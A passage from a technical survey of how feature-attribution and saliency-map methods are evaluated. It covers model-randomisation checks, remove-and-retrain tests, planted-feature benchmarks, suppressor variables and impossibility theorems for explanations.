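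To test whether saliency maps depend on the training labels, the experimenter shuffles the labels across the images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

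Both tests need a measure of how far a map has changed. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

- rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels;
- rank correlation of absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the maps by their means, variances and covariance;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which compares the edges visible in the maps.

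Plain gradients and Grad-CAM both changed substantially and passed. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across its input). Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backprop sends the gradient back from the output to the image, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps together.

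Whether Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test depends on the similarity measure. The bird in one test photograph remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the absolute rank correlation and SSIM stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The factor (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) in the method's formula explains the difference. With a black baseline, the black background of an MNIST image gets zero attribution whatever the weights are, so all the non-zero attributions lie on the digit. The digit therefore stays visible even when random weights scramble the signs of those attributions.

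### Why some maps ignore the later layers

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a theorem that explains why Guided Backprop produces clean pictures. The theorem concerns a network with a layer of random convolutional filters and a layer of random weights above it. A filter *w* fires on an image patch *y* when *w*·*y* > 0. If all the filters that fire on *y* are averaged, their components at right angles to *y* cancel, because they are equally likely to point either way, and the average points along *y*. Guided Backprop adds up the filters that fired, all with positive weights because it discards negative values from the layer above. The sum is approximately a copy of the patch. Across all the patches, the method therefore redraws the image, whichever class the user asked about.

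The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative weights, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that a fairly accurate copy needs at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the learned filters block some patches, such as those without edges. The map still hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a picture of a panda so that VGG-16, a standard image classifier, labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backprop map barely changed.

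A different mechanism affects layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and several related methods. These methods distribute the output score, called relevance, backwards among the units of each layer in turn. One common rule distributes it in proportion to positive contributions only. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) observed in *When Explanations Lie* that under this rule each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and that a long product of such matrices tends to lose information.

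For example, suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other unit in the layer below. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
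| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

Under mild conditions, the product approaches a matrix of the form *c*γᵀ, where *c* and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying any starting vector *v* by this matrix gives *c* times the number γᵀ*v*. The later layers can then change only the map's scale or sign, and researchers normalise the scale away before they display the map.

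Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images. They fed pairs of random relevance vectors into the backward pass and measured the cosine similarity between them, where 1 means the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules. They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

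DeepLIFT avoided this convergence because positive and negative contributions can influence each other during its backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well. They also confirmed a bug in the code behind *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which kept the Guided Backprop maps identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. The original finding that these maps never change was therefore too strong, but the corrected maps still do not depend on the last layer, which determines the final choice between classes.

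### Objections to the randomisation test

A saliency map depends on the image as well as on the network and its training. In an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may well respond to the digit too. The two maps can then match even if the method has no fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the test.

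They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each input placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the espresso's group of classes, so a trained network had to ignore the baboon. In the examples shown, both gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but covered both pictures for a random one, so Guided Backprop passed the randomisation test.

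This is compatible with the theorem about image recovery. Training determines which patches the filters let through, so networks trained on different tasks can produce different Guided Backprop maps. The method is much worse at distinguishing two classes within one network, which the espresso task does not test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measurement itself. Apart from a term for average brightness, the SSIM of two patches *A* and *B* is

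(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is about as low as it can be. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would pass with an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them in the same way.

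Their other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, whatever its weights. A faithful map assigns the lake no relevance before or after randomisation, so the two maps should stay somewhat similar. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have exaggerated the change in the model.

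Several members of this team also developed LRP, one of the methods that the test counts against. Their argument about noise is a theorem, so its validity doesn't depend on who made it. Their argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply to the class comparison by Sixt and colleagues, which randomised no weights. That experiment compared the maps for two classes in one trained network and found them nearly the same.

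Passing the randomisation test therefore establishes little. If a method involves no randomness of its own, a changed map shows that the model's weights affect the map, but the map may still explain nothing. Researchers still cite passes as stronger evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, reports low similarity after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the method is not just an edge detector, but a map could pass and still highlight the wrong regions. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

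A failed test is more informative when the task requires different maps for different models or classes. Researchers have since also used random networks as a control for sparse autoencoders and as the basis of a statistical argument about whether a network has one correct explanation.

### Removing features and retraining

Deletion tests alter the image instead of the model. The experimenter removes pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the model's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that the score may fall because images with missing pixels are unlike those the model was trained on. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites a further problem from Wang and Wang. An algorithm can search directly for the deletion order that changes the prediction most, and that order need not reflect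 how the model normally works.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The experimenter removes the top-ranked pixels, say the top 50%, from every image in the dataset and trains a new network on the altered images. This way, the network is tested on the same kind of images it was trained on. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels held information needed for the task. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and removal level because accuracy varies between training runs.

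After retraining, the experiment no longer measures the model that the attribution explains. Suppose a bank's records list each applicant's debt twice, in pounds and in euros, and the loan model uses only the figure in pounds. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the pounds column. If that column is removed, the retrained model will use euros and predict just as well, so the correct attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds key features of the dataset, more than how well it explains a particular model.

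This makes a poor score hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, removing pixels selected by Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP or Guided Backprop did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The methods may have selected unimportant pixels, or the remaining 30% may have carried the same information.

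The holes can also help the new network, because their positions provide extra cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. A bird-shaped hole, for example, would reveal that the image showed a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), revised for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related benchmark. There is a hint of this bias in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where smoothing its maps was enough for one method to catch up with two higher-scoring ones. SSIM comparisons after randomisation tend to favour noisy maps instead.

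### Agreement among the tests

Binder and colleagues ran randomisation and deletion tests on the same methods. For the deletion test, they replaced regions with a blurred copy to keep the images closer to natural ones. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods on this test, although Guided Backprop had done worse than them under randomisation. ROAR does not resolve this disagreement, because Sixt and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop scored about equally badly on it, and Cai and colleagues found that plain gradients also scored badly.

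| Method | Weights randomised | Regions blurred | Pixels removed, network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | Fails | Better than the other two | Worse than random removal |
| Plain gradient | Passes | Worse than Guided Backprop | Worse than random removal |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on the measure | Worse than Guided Backprop | Worse than random removal |

The first two columns may both be right. In a photograph of a single object, a drawing of the object's edges marks pixels that the model probably needs, so blurring them lowers the score. But the drawing can still be useless for explaining why the model chose one class over another.

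The number of metrics has meanwhile grown. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They found no consensus on which to use. A researcher with a new method can therefore choose among many tests, and a good result on one predicts little about the others.

Cai and colleagues think negative attributions explain ROAR's strange scores. A feature can have a negative attribution because it supports another class more strongly, even if it also helps to identify the correct one. ROAR removes the features with the highest attributions first, so strongly negative features remain and the retrained network learns from them. Cai and colleagues instead keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, expecting a good explanation to preserve accuracy. In the version that needs the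 least computation, they retrain only the final classification layer, so most of the original model stays unchanged.

With 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR ranked Integrated Gradients first of three gradient methods on one dataset and last on another. All the keep-based versions ranked it first on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues take this as support for their versions, because they expected Integrated Gradients to win on theoretical grounds. That reasoning is partly circular, because their expectation rests on the method's use of a baseline, and their test fills the removed pixels with the same baseline, which may favour methods that use it.

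Even this ranking of methods did not hold on larger networks. Cai and colleagues measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing them. A useless pixel ranking scores about zero on this measure. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 9.6. On Swin-T, a transformer-based image classifier, Integrated Gradients fell to 3.3 and SmoothGrad rose to 14.4. Adding noise along the path of Integrated Gradients raised its score to 30.

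They suggest that contributions may cancel along the straight path. Their example is (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features. They propose averaging over other paths, but that would not help in this example. The output is zero at both ends, so completeness requires the two attributions to sum to zero, and the features play identical roles, so symmetry requires the attributions to be equal. Both are therefore zero for any path or average of paths that satisfies these two properties. They also suggest that the path crosses a long stretch where the output barely changes, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

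## Planted features and the dispute over what counts as ground truth, from 2019

Randomisation and deletion tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows which pixels an ordinary image classifier uses. A researcher who controls the training data can come closer to knowing. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The centre's images show cancer more often and have a small timestamp in the corner, so the network may learn to look for the timestamp. Real datasets can contain such cues without anyone's knowledge. A researcher can plant one, train a network, confirm that the network uses the cue, and then check whether an explanation method highlights it.

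Confirming that the network uses the timestamp is the difficult part, because the tumours are still in the pictures. A network could be just as accurate by ignoring the timestamp and finding the tumours, and a correct heat map for that network would not highlight the timestamp.

### Pasted objects

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The dataset has 100,000 images, with each of ten kinds of object appearing equally often in each of ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on images with either the object or the scene missing.

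| Network | Full image | Object removed | Scene replaced by grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy, so each network depends on what it was meant to depend on. Yang and Kim claim only that a dog matters far more to the network that names objects, not that they know exactly how much it matters to either network. Their main score is therefore the average attribution on the object's pixels in the object network minus the average on the same pixels in the scene network. A method that gives every pixel zero scores zero.

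Grad-CAM did best among the heat maps on this score, just behind TCAV, which learns a direction for "dog" from example pictures and measures how the class score changes along it. Guided Backprop drew the dog's edges whether or not the dog mattered. In another test, Yang and Kim add a dog-like patch adjusted so that the network's output hardly changes. The attribution in that region should hardly change either, but for most methods it changed by more than 10% on over 80% of the images. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM were the exceptions. Plain gradients did poorly on the main score, however, so the choice of score affects which method looks best even within one benchmark.

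In a graded version of BAM, dogs appear in every image of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten. The dog is a useful cue for bamboo forests when it appears only there, but becomes useless once it appears in every class. Removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when it appeared in six classes or fewer, and by at most 2 points when it appeared in more. Zhou and colleagues object that a network in such an experiment could rely on the scene alone, however well the dog predicts the label. The removal test answers this objection for BAM, because accuracy would not have fallen if the network had ignored the dog. The objection is stronger for experiments without such a test.

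### Random labels

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by weakening every other cue. They keep each image's original label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then plant a cue that matches the new label. A network that ignores the planted cue has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, nothing in the original photograph predicts the new label. Each of their tasks had 200 test images, and the chance of getting at least 95% of them right by guessing is below 10⁻⁴³.

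They applied this to photographs of similar bird species, with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Almost all the attribution for these networks should fall in the region that the cue can alter. SHAP did best of five methods, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution there. The region covered 40% of the image, so a random map would have put 40% there.

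The region that counts as correct must allow for a network using the absence of a cue. Suppose images in one class have a watermark at the top and images in the other have it at the bottom. The network may recognise the second class by the lack of a watermark at the top. A correct map would then highlight the blank top edge, so Zhou and colleagues count attribution at either edge as correct. The methods often identified the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, can easily hide a watermark to test its effect, but it cannot easily add one.

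When *r* is above 0.5, the bird also helps to predict the label, and no single division of credit between bird and cue is obviously right. Zhou and colleagues apply Shapley's rule to accuracy, treating the planted region and the rest of the picture as the two players. For a perfect network, the region alone gives an accuracy of 1, the rest alone gives at most *r*, and neither gives 0.5. The region's average marginal contribution is therefore at least ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − *r*)], or at least 1.5 − *r* as a share of the total gain. At *r* = 0.8, the region should get at least 70% of the credit. As *r* rose, SHAP's attribution to the region fell as expected for watermarks, but not for the other cues. This is weaker evidence than the result at *r* = 0.5, because the bound divides accuracy over a dataset, whereas an attribution divides a single output.

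They ran a similar test on beer reviews with random labels, changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The classifier was over 97% accurate. Its attention mechanism weights the words, and people often read such weights as an explanation. The articles received 8.6% of the weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

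A user who already suspects that the network relies on the timestamp has little need for a heat map. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the user can run the network on the same image with and without the timestamp and compare the predictions. Explanations would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody has thought of. These cues are also harder to test for, because the user must notice something odd without being told where to look.

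In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a spurious background in pictures of birds and dogs, and found that attribution maps could reveal it. When they asked people to judge whether animal classifiers were defective, the participants relied mainly on the predictions and failed to identify defective models from the maps. Zhou and colleagues have since cast doubt on the use of the background as ground truth. They report that a network trained on this dataset was highly accurate on the animal alone and on the background alone, so a correct map need not ignore the animal.

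A follow-up by Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), separates cues the user knows about from cues the user does not. The team trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs with a planted tag, stripe or background blur, and confirmed that the networks relied on it. If the user knows about the cue, the test is whether the map highlights it. If the user does not, the available images may not contain it. The user then has reason for concern only if the explanations look different from those of a normal network on normal images.

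The methods were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially when it was blur. This limitation is serious but unsurprising, because a heat map can point to a tag, but someone who sees a blurred background highlighted has to guess what about it matters. The attribution methods also highlighted a cue on which the model did not depend. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their planted cues were and found that no method was reliable on the faint ones, which a person is least likely to notice unaided.

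They advise developers to test their chosen method before explaining a real model, by training another model that must use a known cue of the kind the developers fear and checking that the method finds it. The extra work is small compared with the harm of a misdiagnosis, but the test covers only the kinds of cue that someone has thought to plant.

### Questions about one object in a scene

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) took their ground truth from the task. Their images show three to ten computer-generated shapes on a grey surface, and the network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The correct heat map should highlight that sphere, and a different question about the same image should produce a different map. They wrote 39,761 questions about single objects and 100,000 harder ones that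 involve comparing, counting or locating objects. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly.

They score a map by the share of its attribution that falls on the target object. A second score, which a few pixels with extreme values affect less, takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object has and asks what fraction of them lie on it. For correctly answered single-object questions, the averages were:

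| Method | Attribution on the target | Top pixels on the target | Attribution on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

This nearly reverses the results of the randomisation tests, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that the randomisation tests are too far removed from the prediction task. Samek helped develop LRP, the top-scoring method, and the team tuned every method on the same benchmark it used to report results. Tuning made a large difference to Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.71 with the dataset's average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors used. Someone explaining a real model has no ground truth to help them choose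 a baseline.

The two kinds of test also measure different things. A map that highlights the cyan sphere whether the user asks why the network answered "metal" or why it did not answer "rubber" would score well on CLEVR-XAI. But it would fail the comparison between classes by Sixt and colleagues, who found that the maps from many LRP rules do not depend on the later layers. LRP could therefore be good at locating the region the network used without showing what in that region determined the answer.

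Grad-CAM ranks at the top on BAM and at the bottom on CLEVR-XAI, probably because its maps are coarse and many of the CLEVR shapes are small, while BAM's objects are between a third and half the size of the scene. When Arras and colleagues kept only targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's score for top-ranked pixels rose from 0.17 to 0.55. BAM's main score also compares two maps from different networks, so attribution that extends past the edge of the object has little effect on it.

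The ground truth in CLEVR-XAI assumes that the network uses the target object to answer the question. The team acknowledges that the network might use an object's shadow to judge its shape, and the masks exclude shadows. To support the assumption, they restricted the test to questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself, and found similar scores. They conclude that the network mainly uses the target, but this conclusion relies on the heat maps being tested. Covering the other objects and checking that the answer stays the same would have provided independent evidence.

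### Exact answers for tables of numbers

Benchmarks for tabular data can score the values of attributions as well as their location. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a suite that generates features from known probability distributions. Conditional averages, which an analyst can only estimate from real records, therefore have exact formulas. Suppose two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation ρ. If the second has the value *x*₂, the first follows a normal distribution with mean ρ*x*₂ and variance 1 − ρ². Averaging the model's output over such distributions gives the payoff of every coalition of features, and so the true conditional Shapley values.

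The score is the correlation between a method's attributions and these true values. On a small neural network with ρ = 0.5, SHAP scored 0.81 and LIME 0.71. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that estimates conditional averages, scored 0.93. Random numbers scored about zero. On a related test of single-feature changes, the methods generally did worse as the features became more correlated, and LIME's score fell by up to 90% at ρ = 0.99.

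Liu and colleagues also ran several established tests of faithfulness on the same model, and the results showed little agreement. A method called breakDown, which adds features greedily in order of their effect, came last when compared with the true Shapley values, at −0.13, but first on a test called monotonicity, at 0.56. The monotonicity result means little because random attributions scored 0.53. The suite can also imitate real data. For a dataset of wines with 11 measurements, Liu and colleagues copied the correlations between the measurements and labelled the artificial wines by their resemblance to real ones. SHAPR again came closest to the true values.

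Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, derived the correct explanation from the model itself instead of from Shapley's rule. They built models that are sums of separate terms, so each term's contribution to an output is known exactly. Some were random formulas, and others were additive models and networks trained on real data. They measured error as the cosine distance between the true and reported contributions, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

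SHAP had errors of 0.003 or less on three real tabular datasets. LIME's errors there ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. For SHAP this is largely what the theorem about additive models predicts. The more surprising result concerns SHAPR, which had beaten SHAP in XAI-Bench:

| Test | Correct answer | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, correlated features (higher is better) | Conditional Shapley values | 0.81 | 0.93 |
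| Carmichael and Scheirer, house prices, additive model (lower is better) | The model's own terms | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Carmichael and Scheirer, house prices, neural network (lower is better) | The model's own terms | 0.001 | 0.209 |

The coin example suggests why. The model used only one of two identical features, but conditional Shapley values gave each feature half the credit. That split is correct under XAI-Bench and an error under an additive test, so SHAPR may be estimating conditional Shapley values well in both cases. This kind of benchmark builds in a definition of importance and favors methods designed for it.

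Models with interactions need an extra step, because a term such as debt × years in the job can't be divided uniquely between its two features. Carmichael and Scheirer add up the attributions to debt and years and compare the sum with the term. This is fair but lenient, since attributions of −0.15 and +0.02 get the same score as −0.30 and +0.17. If interactions linked all the features, only the total could be compared, and any method that satisfied completeness would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, therefore add a measure of how closely the groups match, which shows when a method has passed only for this reason. Even under the lenient comparison, every method's errors grew on the 2,000 random formulas as the number of features and the size of the interactions increased. Ordinary neural networks contain more interactions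 than these models did.

### What predicts the label and what the model learned

A model trained on data with a planted feature will not necessarily use that feature, and this matters most when several cues would be enough for the prediction. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer made this argument about graph neural networks, which work on points joined by edges, in *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (2021). A typical benchmark attaches a small pattern, such as five points in the shape of a house, to a larger graph and scores an explanation by whether it highlights the pattern. But a network may recognise the pattern from only a few of its edges, or it may predict one class by default, without needing evidence for it. In either case, an explanation that correctly shows how the network made its prediction gets a low score.

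Cai and colleagues point out that standard learning theory does not guarantee that a trained model uses each feature according to its true importance. High accuracy is evidence of this only if the model has no other way to achieve it, as with the relabelled bird pictures.

Newer benchmarks do not always ensure that the model has learned the planted rules. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods Using Synthetic Ground Truth Datasets*, an early report on a doctoral project, Moustafa (2025) generates tables with 48 features and labels different groups of records by different rules. The features in a record's rule count as the correct explanation for that record. Moustafa trained a standard model on each of about 4,000 such datasets and kept 11 that span the whole range of model performance, so that the suite would vary in difficulty. On the hardest datasets,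 the model has presumably failed to learn some of the rules, so a method that faithfully reported the model's mistakes would score lower than one that guessed the rule.

*AttributionLab* (2023) uses artificial data and networks whose weights are set by hand instead of trained, so both the rule and its implementation are known. This setup is less realistic, and *AttributionLab* describes it as a controlled laboratory for testing methods before deployment. Researchers have since applied the same idea to transformers with known circuits, and have implanted known behaviours in large language models.

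### Suppressor variables

Knowing exactly what a model computes does not end the dispute. Suppose one microphone records a voice *y* together with the hum *n* of a machine, and another, next to the machine, records only the hum:

*x*₁ = *y* + *n*, *x*₂ = *n*.

The voice and the hum are independent, so *x*₂ alone provides no information about *y*. Yet the model *f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the voice perfectly. Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction only by cancelling noise in another variable.

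Take a moment when *y* = 3 and *n* = 2, so that *x*₁ = 5, *x*₂ = 2 and *f* = 3. Let both *y* and *n* have mean 0 and variance 1, and use zero as the baseline. Integrated Gradients, Baseline Shapley and SHAP with marginal averages all give 5 to *x*₁ and −2 to *x*₂. Conditional averages do not remove the suppressor either. Knowing only *x*₁ = 5, the best estimate of the voice is half of that, 2.5, since the voice and the hum vary equally. Knowing only *x*₂, the estimate stays at 0. Knowing both gives 3. The Shapley values are therefore

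φ₁ = ½[(2.5 − 0) + (3 − 0)] = 2.75,
φ₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (3 − 2.5)] = 0.25.

In brain imaging, researchers train a linear model to predict, say, what a person is looking at, and then read its weights as a map of the brain regions involved. Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a region carrying only noise can get a large weight. Wilming, Haufe and others later proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), they analyzed many popular methods on a two-feature example and found that most give some importance to the suppressor, a feature that has no such association but helps the model remove noise from the other feature. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform, adopts the same criterion and argues that explanation methods must first correctly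 identify the features that meet it.

The best argument for calling the weight on *x*₂ an error is that people act on explanations. A doctor who sees a brain region highlighted will assume it is involved in the disease, and might test it, treat it or publish the finding. If the region only supplies noise for the model to subtract, that work is wasted. Haufe and colleagues offer an alternative for linear models, which in its simplest form replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. Here *f* = *y*, so the covariance is 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, as the doctor would want.

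The best argument for giving *x*₂ importance is that an explanation that left it out would misdescribe the model. Setting *x*₂ to zero changes the output from 3 to 5. If the second microphone breaks, the model's predictions fail, and an engineer whose explanation gave *x*₂ no importance would have no warning. Using *x*₂ also makes the model more accurate. The best possible prediction from *x*₁ alone has an average squared error of ½, and adding *x*₂ reduces it to zero.

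Both arguments succeed because the engineer and the doctor are asking different questions. The engineer wants to know which inputs *f* depends on, and the weight of −1 is correct for that question. The doctor wants to know which measurements are related to *y*, and *x*₂ is not. Liu and colleagues use the terms of Chen and others, who distinguish explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". Chen and others recommend marginal averages for explaining why a model refused a loan, and conditional averages for studying which genes affect the response to a drug.

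The microphone example shows that this choice does not settle the matter, because "true to the data" is ambiguous. Alone, *x*₂ carries no information about *y*, but it becomes highly informative once *x*₁ is known, which the conditional Shapley value of 0.25 reflects. A definition based on each feature's own association with the label also misses features that matter only in combination. If a label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone is associated with the label, so the definition would give both no importance even though together they determine it.

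The same ambiguity affects the planted-feature tests. Zhou and colleagues require that a feature independent of the label get no attribution from a well-performing model, reasoning that relying on such a feature can only hurt performance. That is true of the white border they add to random images, which is unrelated to anything else in the picture, but not of the second microphone, which is indispensable to the model even though it is independent of the voice.

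A scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model therefore needs more than a faithful explanation. The model must also have captured the relationship of interest, and the scientist must rule out that a highlighted feature only cancels noise. In the microphone example, checking whether *x*₂ predicts *y* by itself would be enough to raise that possibility. Even a feature that passes this check may be a by-product of *y* rather than a cause, and no attribution computed from the model and its training data can reliably reveal this.

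## Theorems on what attributions cannot tell, from 2019

From 2019, researchers proved that some failures affect every attribution method with certain properties. A bad benchmark result is less conclusive, because someone may still invent a better method. A typical proof finds two models that differ in the respect the user cares about but must receive the same explanation.

### Conflicts between desirable properties

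In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret proved an early result of this kind for piecewise-linear models, which include ReLU networks. Such a model divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function *w*·*x* + *b* in each. Srinivas and Fleuret wanted a saliency map to have two properties. *Weak dependence* means that the map depends only on *w* and *b*, not on the input's position within the region. Plain gradients have this property. *Completeness*, which they define more loosely than the adding-up axiom, means that the map and the input together determine the output.

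*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that, in general, no saliency map for a piecewise-linear model can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence on the input. Completeness means that the map and the input together determine the model's output. Weak dependence means that the map stays the same within each region where the model is linear. With *D* input features, a map consists of *D* numbers, but a linear function has *D* + 1 parameters, the *D* weights and the constant. If the map varies continuously with these parameters, two different linear functions must share a map, so the map and the input cannot always determine the output. For example, 2*x* + 1 and 2*x* + 5 both have a gradient of 2.

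Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it has to violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Input | Attribution to *x*₁ | Attribution to *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

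Near all three inputs, a small change to *x*₁ has three times the effect of the same change to *x*₂. The attributions still validly divide the total rise, because *x*₂ had the larger effect on the first part of the path. But anyone who reads them as sensitivities will be wrong about the first input. Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by giving attributions to the network's internal constants as well as its inputs, which makes the explanation longer than a saliency map.

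Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP's regression method, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure error. This leads to a "no free lunch" theorem that when no permitted explanation matches the model everywhere, each one fits badly in some neighbourhood, however well it fits in another. For example, suppose the model is *t*² for *t* between −1 and 1, and the explanations are straight lines. Every line misses *t*² by at least ½ somewhere in that range, so a line that fits almost perfectly near 0 must fail elsewhere.

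In *Attribution-Based Explanations That Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) use "recourse" to mean advice on what to change to get a different decision, and call an explanation robust if it varies continuously with the input. Suppose a model approves anyone with *x* ≤ −1 or *x* ≥ 1, and applicants can change *x* by at most 1. An applicant at −0.5 has to move down and an applicant at 0.5 has to move up, so the attribution should be negative for the first and positive for the second. A continuous attribution must then be zero somewhere in between. An applicant at that point gets no advice, even though a change of at most 1 would get them approved.

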